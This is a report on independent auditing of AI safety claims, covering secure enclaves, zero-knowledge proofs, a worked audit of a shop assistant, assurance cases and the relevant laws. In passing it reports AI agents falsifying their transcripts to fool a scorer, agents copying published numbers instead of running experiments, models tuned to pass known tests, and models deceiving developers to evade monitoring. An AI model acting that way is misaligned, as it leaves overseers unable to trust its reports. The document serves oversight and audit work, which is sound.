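Companies and auditors can limit what each side learns in several ways.

| Method | What the auditor sees | What the company sees | What it establishes | Use on real models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Files on the company's premises or devices, without taking copies | Possibly every file she opens | What those files contain | Yes, after the Hugging Face break-in |
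| Clean team | A few named people see the secrets; their colleagues see only the conclusions | Who had access to what | What the few people found, if their colleagues trust them | Common in company mergers; a proposal for AI audits |
| Redaction with reasons | The whole record; the public sees a report with marked gaps | The report before publication | That something is missing and why | Yes, in reports on OpenAI and Anthropic |
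| Secure enclave | Only the agreed result | Only the agreed result | That the agreed program ran on the files supplied | Only on small systems outside production |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An output and a proof | The auditor's question | That one fixed model produced that output | Research prototypes; apparently no audit of a leading model |

On-site review is the easiest to arrange, but it lets the company watch the tests. A company that learns which tests an auditor runs can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a testing environment in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests. This conflicts with having employees watch the auditors. As a compromise, employees could check what an auditor takes out of the building without seeing what she types.

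In a merger, a clean team reads the other company's confidential files and stays out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An auditor of an AI company could similarly let two of her staff read the training details under a strict confidentiality agreement. Those two would tell their colleagues only whether the details support the company's claim. With the work split this way, the person who notices an odd training method may never meet the person who noticed the odd behaviour it caused. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive for any auditor to read. The investigators at OpenAI found several serious errors in such summaries, which they could find only because they had the transcripts.

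Redaction restricts what other people see without limiting what the auditor sees. Its value depends on who decides what to cut. According to Stan, Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. When something is cut, readers need to know what kind of fact is missing and whether a conclusion depends on it, and the reason "commercially sensitive" explains neither.

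#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read its contents while a program runs. Running an audit inside one could hide the builder's weights from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the builder.

First, the two sides agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the score. The chip loads the program and signs a hash of it with a key built into the hardware, so both sides can check that nobody has swapped the program. Each side then encrypts its own files so that only that enclave can open them. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

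The score is then as trustworthy as the chip, the program and the files. To check that the builder supplied the weights its customers use, the auditor would need to compare a hash of the weights in the enclave with one from the live service. If the enclave releases only a score, she cannot read the failures, so she may want the agreed program to also release a few redacted examples.

Brundage and colleagues report one trial with a leading developer. OpenMined, which makes software for working with private data, tested that software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on enclaves in Nvidia's H100 chips. The software protected both sides' material, but the trial used only small AI systems that were not in production.

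#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The builder first publishes a commitment to its weights, a code that hides the weights but lets the auditor detect any later change to them. The auditor then sends a question, and the builder returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

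Some calculations can be checked without repeating them, and with much less work. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The ordinary method of computing A × B takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million. If C is wrong, the two results will still match at most half the time. After 20 checks with new random lists, a wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all.

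On its own, this shortcut would require the auditor to see the weights. A zero-knowledge proof makes comparable checks on disguised values, so the auditor learns only whether they match. The main obstacle to using such proofs with large models is that producing the disguised values and the proof typically takes far more computing than running the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, a 2024 paper by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues that Goyal and colleagues cite, describes how to audit models this way.

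The proof covers a single calculation. Customers would know they were getting the audited model if the builder attached a proof to every reply, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. A valid proof that the model answered 2,000 questions also does not show that the questions were good.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose tying the strength of a claim to who has been able to check it. They designed three tiers of disclosure for safety claims in NeurIPS conference papers, but the tiers could also apply to any builder's report.

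The public tier is the default. The builder publishes its questions, code, grading instructions and model version, with enough explanation for others to rerun the test. Its claim then has the full support of the evidence. The controlled tier is for material that would be dangerous to publish but a few qualified people can review in confidence. The public receives a summary, the reasons for each redaction and a statement of what the reviewers examined. This evidence gives a claim strong but qualified support.

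The restricted tier covers material that even confidential reviewers cannot see, such as a working test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The builder must explain why it cannot use either of the other tiers. It may mention the result as background, but it may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling the claim". If the shop assistant's builder let nobody see its attack tests, it could report that it had run some and found no leaks, but it could not cite them as proof that the assistant was secure.

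They illustrate the tiers with an invented model, Frontier-7B. Its developer claims that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret questions about weapons, which puts the claim in the controlled tier. The reviewers find adequate support for it but list three weaknesses. The grading model disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-question sample, and the developer had not allowed for this when comparing the score with the threshold. The developer also had not tested the model as an agent or checked whether the model recognised the test. A second claim, that training raised the model's refusal rate on public questions from 71% to 94%, is in the public tier. A third, that the developer saw no serious incidents in 90 days of use, is in the restricted tier and serves only as context.

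A builder could try to avoid scrutiny by calling everything too dangerous to share, so reviewers may challenge the tier it chooses. If the builder refuses to move to a more open tier, it would have to accept a weaker claim. Companies might respond by publishing elsewhere, but Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that when a company can't arrange even a confidential review, readers learn something about its claim.

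A more serious objection is that confidential review only shifts customers' trust from the builder to the reviewers, whose evidence they cannot check either. The few people qualified to do such reviews often have ties to the companies, and a leak would be irreversible. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond by proposing rules for the reviewers. Academics on the panel could not have received money from a leading AI company in the past two years, and any member who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years would step aside. Reviewers would work in a secure environment that logs their access and prevents copying, and they would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words that includes their doubts.

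The reply is fairly convincing about trust. A panel whose members gain nothing from the product's success is a better judge than the company that sells it, and a second panel can examine the same files if someone disputes the first verdict. The reply is less convincing about leaks, because access logs may show who stole a file but can't make it secret again. The danger depends on the file, because the builder could replace leaked test questions but could never recall leaked weights. In the simulated audits, the probes never needed the weights. For the lies they had trained on, they needed little more than one hidden layer, which a company could often supply from its own machines.

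## How an auditor reaches or rejects the builder's conclusion

An auditor with a complete record and enough access must still decide whether the builder's claim is true. Brundage and colleagues want her to set the standard for sufficient evidence in advance, so that she cannot change it after seeing the results. They concede that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for leading AI systems. They also want her to record her methods and reasoning well enough for a second auditor to repeat the work.

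She can take the steps in the order below, which puts most of the cheap checks before the expensive ones.

| Step | What the auditor does | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims | Writes down each claim with its scope | Claims that no result could disprove; a narrow result presented as a broad one |
| Map the evidence | Matches each claim with the files that should support it | Claims with nothing behind them; evidence for a different claim |
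| Confirm versions | Compares the manifests of the tested and released systems | Results from another system |
| Recalculate | Works out the score again from the stored grades | Arithmetic slips; wrong totals; attempts left out of the count |
| Regrade a sample | Has people judge stored replies again | A grader that misses failures or raises false alarms |
| Rerun a sample | Runs the same test items again on the same version | Altered or invented replies; unrecorded settings; a lucky run |
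| Retest | Runs new tests of her own | A test that leaves out important cases; a system tuned to pass it |
| Resolve disagreements | Hears the builder's objections and checks them | Her own mistakes; vague definitions |
| State a conclusion | Says how far the evidence supports each claim | A conclusion stronger than the evidence |

She may not need every step. If the log turns out to describe another version, there is little point in regrading it.

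### Listing the claims

Builders often word the same claim slightly differently in sales pages, contracts and safety reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a claim inventory, where the builder lists each safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to check it and the uncertainty that remains. The scope statement identifies the version tested, where the test ran, which other components were switched on, and how real use might differ. The statement for their invented model, Frontier-7B, shows that the developer tested a launch candidate with weakened refusals and no safeguards. Those settings suit measuring a dangerous capability, but the result cannot show whether the safeguards work.

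Suppose the auditor finds three claims about the shop assistant: "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed", "the assistant is secure" and "we retest after every change". No test result could disprove the second claim, because "secure" is too vague, so she asks the builder to reword or drop it. The retesting claim is about what the staff do, so she checks it by comparing the dates of manifest changes with the dates of test runs. To check the attack claim, she needs every attack and reply, the grades, the grader's instructions and the manifests.

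Vishwarupe and colleagues also separate descriptive results, such as "eight of 2,000 attacks succeeded," from normative claims, such as "the assistant is therefore safe enough to release." To support the normative claim, the builder has to explain why 1% is an acceptable limit. An auditor can confirm the number of successful attacks and still find that no one justified the limit.

### What a matching rerun proves

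If a rerun produces the published number, the result looks solid, but the rerun itself may be faulty. In one experiment in *ReproBridge* (2026), AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 1,029 tasks that involved reproducing a result from researchers' released code. They matched the number in 805. Two AI auditors then inspected how the agents had got there. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rejected 63 of the matches as invalid, and Claude rejected 41. (An agent could, for instance, copy a number from the paper without running the experiment.)

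The two AI auditors disagreed much more about agents built on Sonnet 5. Of 838 matches, Codex rejected 51 and Claude rejected four. Human reviewers checked 818 outcomes and found that each AI auditor had wrongly rejected four of the 779 valid ones. At that rate, about four of Codex's 51 rejections would be wrong, so Claude probably missed most of the invalid matches. Claude was also checking agents built on another Claude model, but it isn't clear from these figures whether that affected its decisions.

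A mismatch can be equally misleading. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes reruns of three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. For one test, the researchers could not compare the new scores with the official ones because the same recipe had selected different questions. The data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. An auditor should therefore check that the questions match before suspecting the builder.

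Asking staff about oddities in the log can also help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an engineer whose team had run one set of tests twice. The first run showed a six-point swing on a reasoning test, and the engineer thought of three possible causes, including ordinary variation between runs. The second run gave results in the usual range, and the engineer sent out the report. When the auditor asked which of the three had caused the swing, the engineer did not know.

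The engineer passes under the paper's grading rules because they noticed the anomaly, recorded it and gave reasons for leaving it unresolved. An auditor checking the score should be stricter, since the engineer repeated only the run that looked wrong. The report should include both runs unless someone can show that the first was faulty.

An auditor who reruns the builder's test exactly may be repeating an invalid test. Suppose every attack in the builder's set is in English, although a third of the shop's customers write in German. The auditor could rerun all the attacks, get identical replies and agree with every grade, and still not know how the system responds to attacks in German. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and pass marks, and companies to promise not to train on the auditors' questions. An auditor can also plant canary data, distinctive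 text that would reveal if a later model had trained on her test.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the shop assistant's builder claims an attack success rate below 1% on a defined set of 2,000 attacks. The builder ran each attack once, and a model grader marked eight as successful. The measured success rate is 0.4%, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.8%, so the claim looks sound.

The auditor confirms that the manifests match the released version and that the stored grades give 0.4%. She reads the eight successes and agrees with the grader on all of them. She then randomly picks 400 of the 1,992 attempts marked as resisted, and two people grade them without seeing how the grader marked them. They find four successes that the grader missed. In each one, the assistant revealed part of an address, a case the grader's instructions did not mention.

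Four in 400 is 1%. If the grader missed the same share of successes throughout, the estimated success rate is

(8 + 1,992 × 4/400) / 2,000 ≈ 1.4%.

This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only four cases. The 95% interval for the share of missed successes runs from about 0.27% to 2.5%. Adding the eight known successes gives a total of 13 to 59 successes, or a success rate of roughly 0.7% to 2.9%.

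The evidence no longer supports the claim, but the auditor has not refuted it. The claim requires fewer than 20 successes, and she has confirmed 12. It would still hold if the 1,592 attempts that nobody has regraded contained at most seven more. She needs to regrade more of them. At two minutes each, one person could read them all in about 53 hours.

Meanwhile, she reruns 200 of the attacks, chosen at random, and none succeeds. That would happen 45% of the time if the true rate were 0.4% and 6% of the time if it were 1.4%. The rerun somewhat favours the builder, but it is too small to rule out either rate. She also writes 60 attacks in German, and six succeed. These don't count against a claim about the builder's own attack set, but a shop with German customers would want to know about them.

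The builder objects that two of the four missed successes revealed only the name of a town. Without those two, the estimate falls to 0.9%, with a range of about 0.5% to 2.2%. The builder had defined the forbidden outcome as revealing "any detail of an order", so the auditor is right to count both. She can also point out that the claim lacks support even without those two cases. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors before a report is final. The auditor would record each objection and her response, and an arbitrator would settle any remaining disputes while the rest of the audit continued.

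Suppose she then regrades everything and finds 15 more successes, for a total of 27, or 1.35%. If the builder meant that fewer than 1% of these 2,000 attempts succeeded, the claim is false. If the builder meant that an attack from the set has less than a 1% chance of succeeding whenever someone tries it, the result of this one run still depends partly on luck, and the range is 0.9% to 2.0%. In that case, the evidence counts against the claim but doesn't quite rule it out. The builder and the auditor should have agreed on the meaning when they listed the claims.

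#### The effect of a version mismatch

Now suppose the versions had not matched. According to the manifests, 800 of the 2,000 attempts ran on a trial version with a stricter filter, which the builder dropped before release because it also blocked honest customers. All eight recorded successes came from the other 1,200 attempts, which ran on the released version. The success rate on that version is 0.67%, with an upper limit of 1.3%, so the record did not support the claim even before regrading.

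Regrading makes the difference larger. Suppose 240 of the 400 regraded attempts were on the released version and included all four missed successes. The estimate for that version is 2.3%, with a range from 1.1% to nearly 5%. The whole range is above 1%, so the auditor can reject the claim. The replies and grades are the same as before, but the estimate is higher because it leaves out the 800 attempts on the stricter version.

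### The argument from evidence to claim

Even a reliable success rate does not show by itself that customers' orders are safe. An assurance case sets out the rest of the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as claims about a system, evidence such as tests and measurements, and an argument that connects them. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence. For the claim that strangers will rarely get order details from the assistant, part of the case could look like this:

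| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Few known attacks succeed | 2,000 graded attempts | The grader misses partial addresses |
| The attacks resemble those that thieves would use | Comparison with past fraud reports | Every attack is in English |
| Customers use the tested version | Manifest identifiers in tests and production traces | The builder changed the filter after the test |
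| Staff would notice a new kind of attack | Alerts and weekly samples of traces | Nobody reads the alerts at weekends |

Engineers use the term "defeater" for anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, *Defeater Cards*, 2026). In the paper's example, the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. The paper reviews 46 others and concludes that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, which makes it hard for an auditor to tell how the builder dealt with them.

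Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each doubt. The card for the grader's mistake would record that the auditor found it by regrading, in which version, and that it affects every result from that grader. It would also record the builder's fix, the remaining risk and what would reopen the question, such as a new grader. They want builders to keep the doubts they rejected as well, with their reasons, so that an auditor can judge whether any were dismissed too easily. So far they have shown only that the cards fit two case studies of their own, and have left user studies for later.

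Builders tend to overlook weaknesses in their own systems, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument. The paper also describes an attempt to calculate how confident anyone could be in part of a case that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and the conclusion depended on all of them. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, the doubts about the components can add up to no more than 5%. If split equally, that is about 0.7% each, which means 99.3% confidence in every component. If the components are independent and confidence in each is 90%, confidence in the conclusion is only 48%.

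Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach 99.3% where people have to judge uncertain future events, and a full case has many more than seven components. Separate arguments for the same claim might help, since the claim could still hold if one of them failed. Even so, Barrett and colleagues found that trying to estimate the numbers can improve a case. An auditor could reasonably use such estimates to decide which doubt to investigate next, but she should be wary of a builder who advertises "95% confidence" based on them.

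### Why testing cannot support very high confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. By the same reasoning, 2,000 conversations without a leak give roughly even odds that the next 2,000 will have none. A shop with a million conversations a month handles 2,000 in about an hour and a half.

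Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing one system for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, and testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. The test conditions would also have to match real use, the method of judging failures would have to be correct, and the test would have to finish without a failure.

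Regulators can certify aircraft because engineers test each system and also examine how it works and why it should contain few or no faults. If that examination makes them 95% confident that a system has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate, n hours of testing without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more hours without one. A manufacturer can then start with a small fleet and use each year without a failure to justify the next year's operation. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of understanding infeasible for current AI, whose behaviour comes from training on examples and not from a design that engineers can inspect.

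Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI with simpler parts that engineers can fully check. The shop's fix to order_lookup, which now rejects requests without an order number, is one such part. With it, a claim about leaks through the tool depends much less on the model. But they note that such a guard needs a well-defined requirement. A programmer can write a rule that requires an order number far more easily than one that prevents harmful medical advice.

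Many claims need much less confidence than this. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a failure rate of one in a thousand might need only "weak" assurance, and the shop's limit of one in a hundred is even less demanding. Testing can support the claim that the system meets this limit if the tests are valid and the grades are right.

### A framework tried on two systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, presents a different procedure, which assesses a system against good practice instead of starting from the builder's claims. The procedure includes interview questions, a scoring matrix, a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, and a report template that draws on business accounting.

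The matrix covers about 40 topics, such as monitoring and data collection. The assessor gives each topic two scores from "lagging" to "industry-leading", one for the process staff followed and one for the outcome. The system then gets an overall rating from 1 to 4, which depends on its weakest scores. A single "lagging" score limits the rating to 2. If the assessor lacks the access needed to score one or more topics, the rating is 1, "inadequate access".

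The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which had already been retired, and they interviewed four of the firm's employees. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people, including three who used the tool. They also asked six experts for their opinions of the framework.

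The interviews revealed problems that an attack log would not contain. Managers at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was feasible. One of its designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people later in the process but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what each team knew, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool.

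The experts mostly found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. Three thought that assessors' skills or inconsistent judgements could cause errors, and one said those errors could be "quite severe". One called the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. The housing tool's user struggled with some of the questions, which were far from their usual work.

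The researchers describe this early trial as exploratory. They applied their own framework and revised it between the two systems. More importantly, they did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they had no direct evidence for the outcome scores. Under the framework's rules, both systems would presumably have rated a 1. The trial shows that structured interviews can uncover problems in how an organisation builds AI, but not whether the framework can confirm a claim about what a system does.

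The rating scale is also flawed because it gives a lower number to a system the assessor could not examine than to one she examined and found to be bad. A reader who sees only the "1" could mistake it for a judgement of the system's quality.

### Forms of conclusion

Financial auditors distinguish between accounts that are wrong and accounts they could not check. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version of an international auditing standard, sets out this distinction for accounting periods that start on or after 15 December 2026. Under the standard, auditors also consider how far the problem reaches. A problem is "pervasive" if, for instance, it affects many parts of the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them.

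An auditor of AI systems could use four similar conclusions:

| Conclusion | When the auditor reaches it | Example | Nearest financial opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | She has enough evidence, and it bears out the claim | A full regrade finds nine successes in 2,000 attempts on the released version | Unmodified |
| Qualified | The claim holds apart from a limited problem or gap | A claim about all customers holds except for attacks in German | Qualified |
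| Not supported | The evidence falls short of the claim or contradicts it | The estimate for the released version is 2.3% | Adverse, if the evidence contradicts the claim |
| Unable to conclude | She could not get enough evidence, and the gap could change the whole result | The builder kept the grades but deleted the replies | Disclaimer |

The auditor needs to explain a finding of "not supported" because it covers two situations. In the worked example, the claim could still have been true after the first regrade, but it was almost certainly false after she separated the two versions. A shop deciding whether to buy the assistant needs to know which she means.

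*AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, requires a qualified opinion to include the word "except" or "exception". It rules out "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. When evidence is missing, the exception must concern what that evidence might have shown. "Except for any successful attacks among the 30 replies we did not receive" would meet this requirement, but "except for the limits on our access" would not.

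### When the builder withholds evidence

Suppose the builder refuses, halfway through the audit, to hand over the replies. Under IAASA's standard, a financial auditor in this position must ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, she usually has to tell the people who oversee management, such as the board, and look for another way to get the evidence. The auditor of the shop assistant might, for example, rerun the attacks herself and grade the new replies.

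If no alternative supplies the missing evidence, the auditor qualifies her opinion when the possible effects of the gap are limited. When they could be pervasive, she withdraws from the audit if she can, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. The PCAOB has a simpler rule for restrictions imposed by the client. If they significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

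Brundage and colleagues cite both standards to support the adverse inferences they want auditors to draw from an unjustified refusal. But a refusal is not proof under either standard that the accounts are wrong, and an auditor needs evidence of an actual misstatement to give an adverse opinion. By analogy, if the shop's builder withholds the replies, the auditor should conclude that she cannot support the claim, but should not report that it is false. She can still report what she asked for and that the builder gave no good reason for refusing. Customers may well become more suspicious, since a builder with a good record would normally gain by showing it.

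Under IAASA's standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any other problems she has found that would have changed her opinion, so a builder could not hide the four missed successes by cutting off access the next day. She also may not disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole and approve one part of them in the same report. An AI audit may cover a dozen separate claims, and it seems reasonable to give each its own conclusion. But if the builder kept no reliable record of versions, that gap affects every test result, and a clean conclusion about any one of them would be misleading.

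A builder may also have deleted the evidence before the auditor arrived. Under the PCAOB's standard, if evidence about an uncertain matter once existed but is unavailable because of the company's record retention policy, the auditor must qualify or disclaim her opinion, just as if management had refused to provide the evidence. By the same reasoning, an auditor of an AI system would have to qualify or disclaim her conclusion even if the builder had a good privacy reason for deleting traces after 30 days.

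## What laws, standards and agreements require

The auditor of the shop's assistant can report that its builder withheld evidence, but she cannot force the builder to hand it over. A law can require a company to keep records and let someone inspect them, and can fine the company if it refuses. The main AI laws impose some of these requirements, mostly on the largest developers, and they mostly give access to officials.

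The table is current as of December 2026. SB 53 is California's law on the most advanced AI models, and SB 315 is a similar law in Illinois. The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement between six companies and the US government.

| | What the company must record | Who may inspect it | How deeply | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Automatic logs; technical documentation with signed test reports | National authorities; for some systems, an accredited outside body | Documents, logs and datasets; source code as a last resort | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
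| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | How the company trained and tested the model, with the results | The European Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | Documents first, then the model itself | The same maximum fine |
| SB 53 (in force) | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | The public reads what the company publishes; the state receives the incident reports | Only what the company writes | Up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report |
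| SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Much the same, plus a yearly audit report | An independent auditor hired by the company | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal safety controls | An outside auditor hired by the company | Not announced | No penalty |

Voluntary guidance such as NIST AI 800-2 covers test logs in more detail than any of these, and STREAM does the same for published test reports.

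### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its heaviest record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems, such as tools that rank job applicants or assess loan applicants. The shop's assistant would not normally be one of them. If the same company sold a tool for screening job applicants, Article 12 would require the tool to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people could trace dangerous situations and monitor how it works. The company would also have to write technical documentation that identifies the version, describes the tests and includes test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

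It would have to keep the documentation for ten years but the automatic logs for only six months, unless another law required longer. An official investigating a rejected applicant's complaint a year later could read the original test reports but might find no record of what the tool did with that application.

Article 12 is also vague about what a log must contain. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, companies are waiting for technical standards. The standards are late, which is the main reason EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk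 systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

Even then, providers will check most of these systems themselves and attach the CE mark, so no outsider will examine them before they go on sale.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the one that the shop assistant's builder rents, are already in force. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document how they trained and tested them and give the documents to the AI Office on request. Developers of models released earlier have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. If the documents are not enough to settle a question, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. This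 is the strongest right of inspection in the table, but the shop's auditor cannot use it because it belongs to the Commission.

Developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is true in the test setting and not the product of a faulty method. The shop's leak test lacked internal validity because most of it ran against an empty database. A test has external validity if its result is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. The all-English attack set would lack external validity for a shop with German customers. A test is reproducible if someone else can get consistent results with the same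 data, methods and conditions.

The code also requires developers to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples can be enough to expose a badly built test. Five random conversations from the leak test would have only about a 1.5% chance of including one of the six leaks, but they would almost certainly include at least one that ran against the empty database, which a reader who could see the tool calls would notice.

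Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed such an assessment, or unless they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception may matter in practice because so few people are qualified.

### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any.

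*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. So far the law provides much less for government verification than for trusting companies. It gives nobody outside the company a right to see the test runs behind a published summary, and the paper says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

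Incident reports could partly fill the gap, but the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A developer has to report only four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
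- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If a spy copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to tell the state unless somebody was hurt. A signatory to the EU code would have to report the same theft within five days.

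The break-in at Hugging Face also fits the California definition poorly. Nobody died, and nobody has put the damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, but apparently to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could disagree about whether this was deception "against the frontier developer" and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely. Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until that happens, an auditor should not take a short list of reported incidents as evidence that little went wrong.

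### State laws on audits

Illinois copied much of this approach, including the four kinds of incident, and added an audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count Illinois as the third state to impose such duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the other two states have no equivalent requirement for an audit.

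The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, but does not have to decide whether the developer's models are safe. Since the developer writes the framework and chooses its danger thresholds, it could set a threshold far too high, follow its own rules and still receive a clean report. In the shop's case, a similar audit would confirm that staff ran every test required by the data-protection policy, without checking whether the tests could detect a leak.

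The Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. It does not mention access to the model itself, and a developer might argue that "materials" means only documents. The developer may require her to work on its premises and forbid her to copy files, remove them or take notes. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but an auditor without notes cannot leave a record that would let a second auditor repeat her work.

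The auditor's report must describe the audit methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. State officials who ask for the report may also receive a redacted copy. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but the Act sets no retention period for the test runs and transcripts behind the report.

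A developer that does not have the audit done can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU maximum would be $300 million. The Act sets no separate penalty for withholding a file from the auditor. The auditor could report the refusal, and the state's attorney general would have to decide whether an audit without that file still meets the Act's requirement.

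The Act also makes it riskier to rely on the developer's word alone. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. An auditor who finds a gap in the record may therefore also supply evidence that an earlier public statement was misleading.

Two other states, California and Virginia, have passed laws that decide, or begin to decide, who may audit AI systems. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. The group campaigns for such rules and testified at hearings on the California bills. Under California's SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on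 it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, which legislators could consider in early 2027. As the group describes them, none of these laws requires a developer to commission an audit.

### The White House Accord

The US government has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. The companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress.

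Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. He told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

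The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety; hire an external auditor; announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
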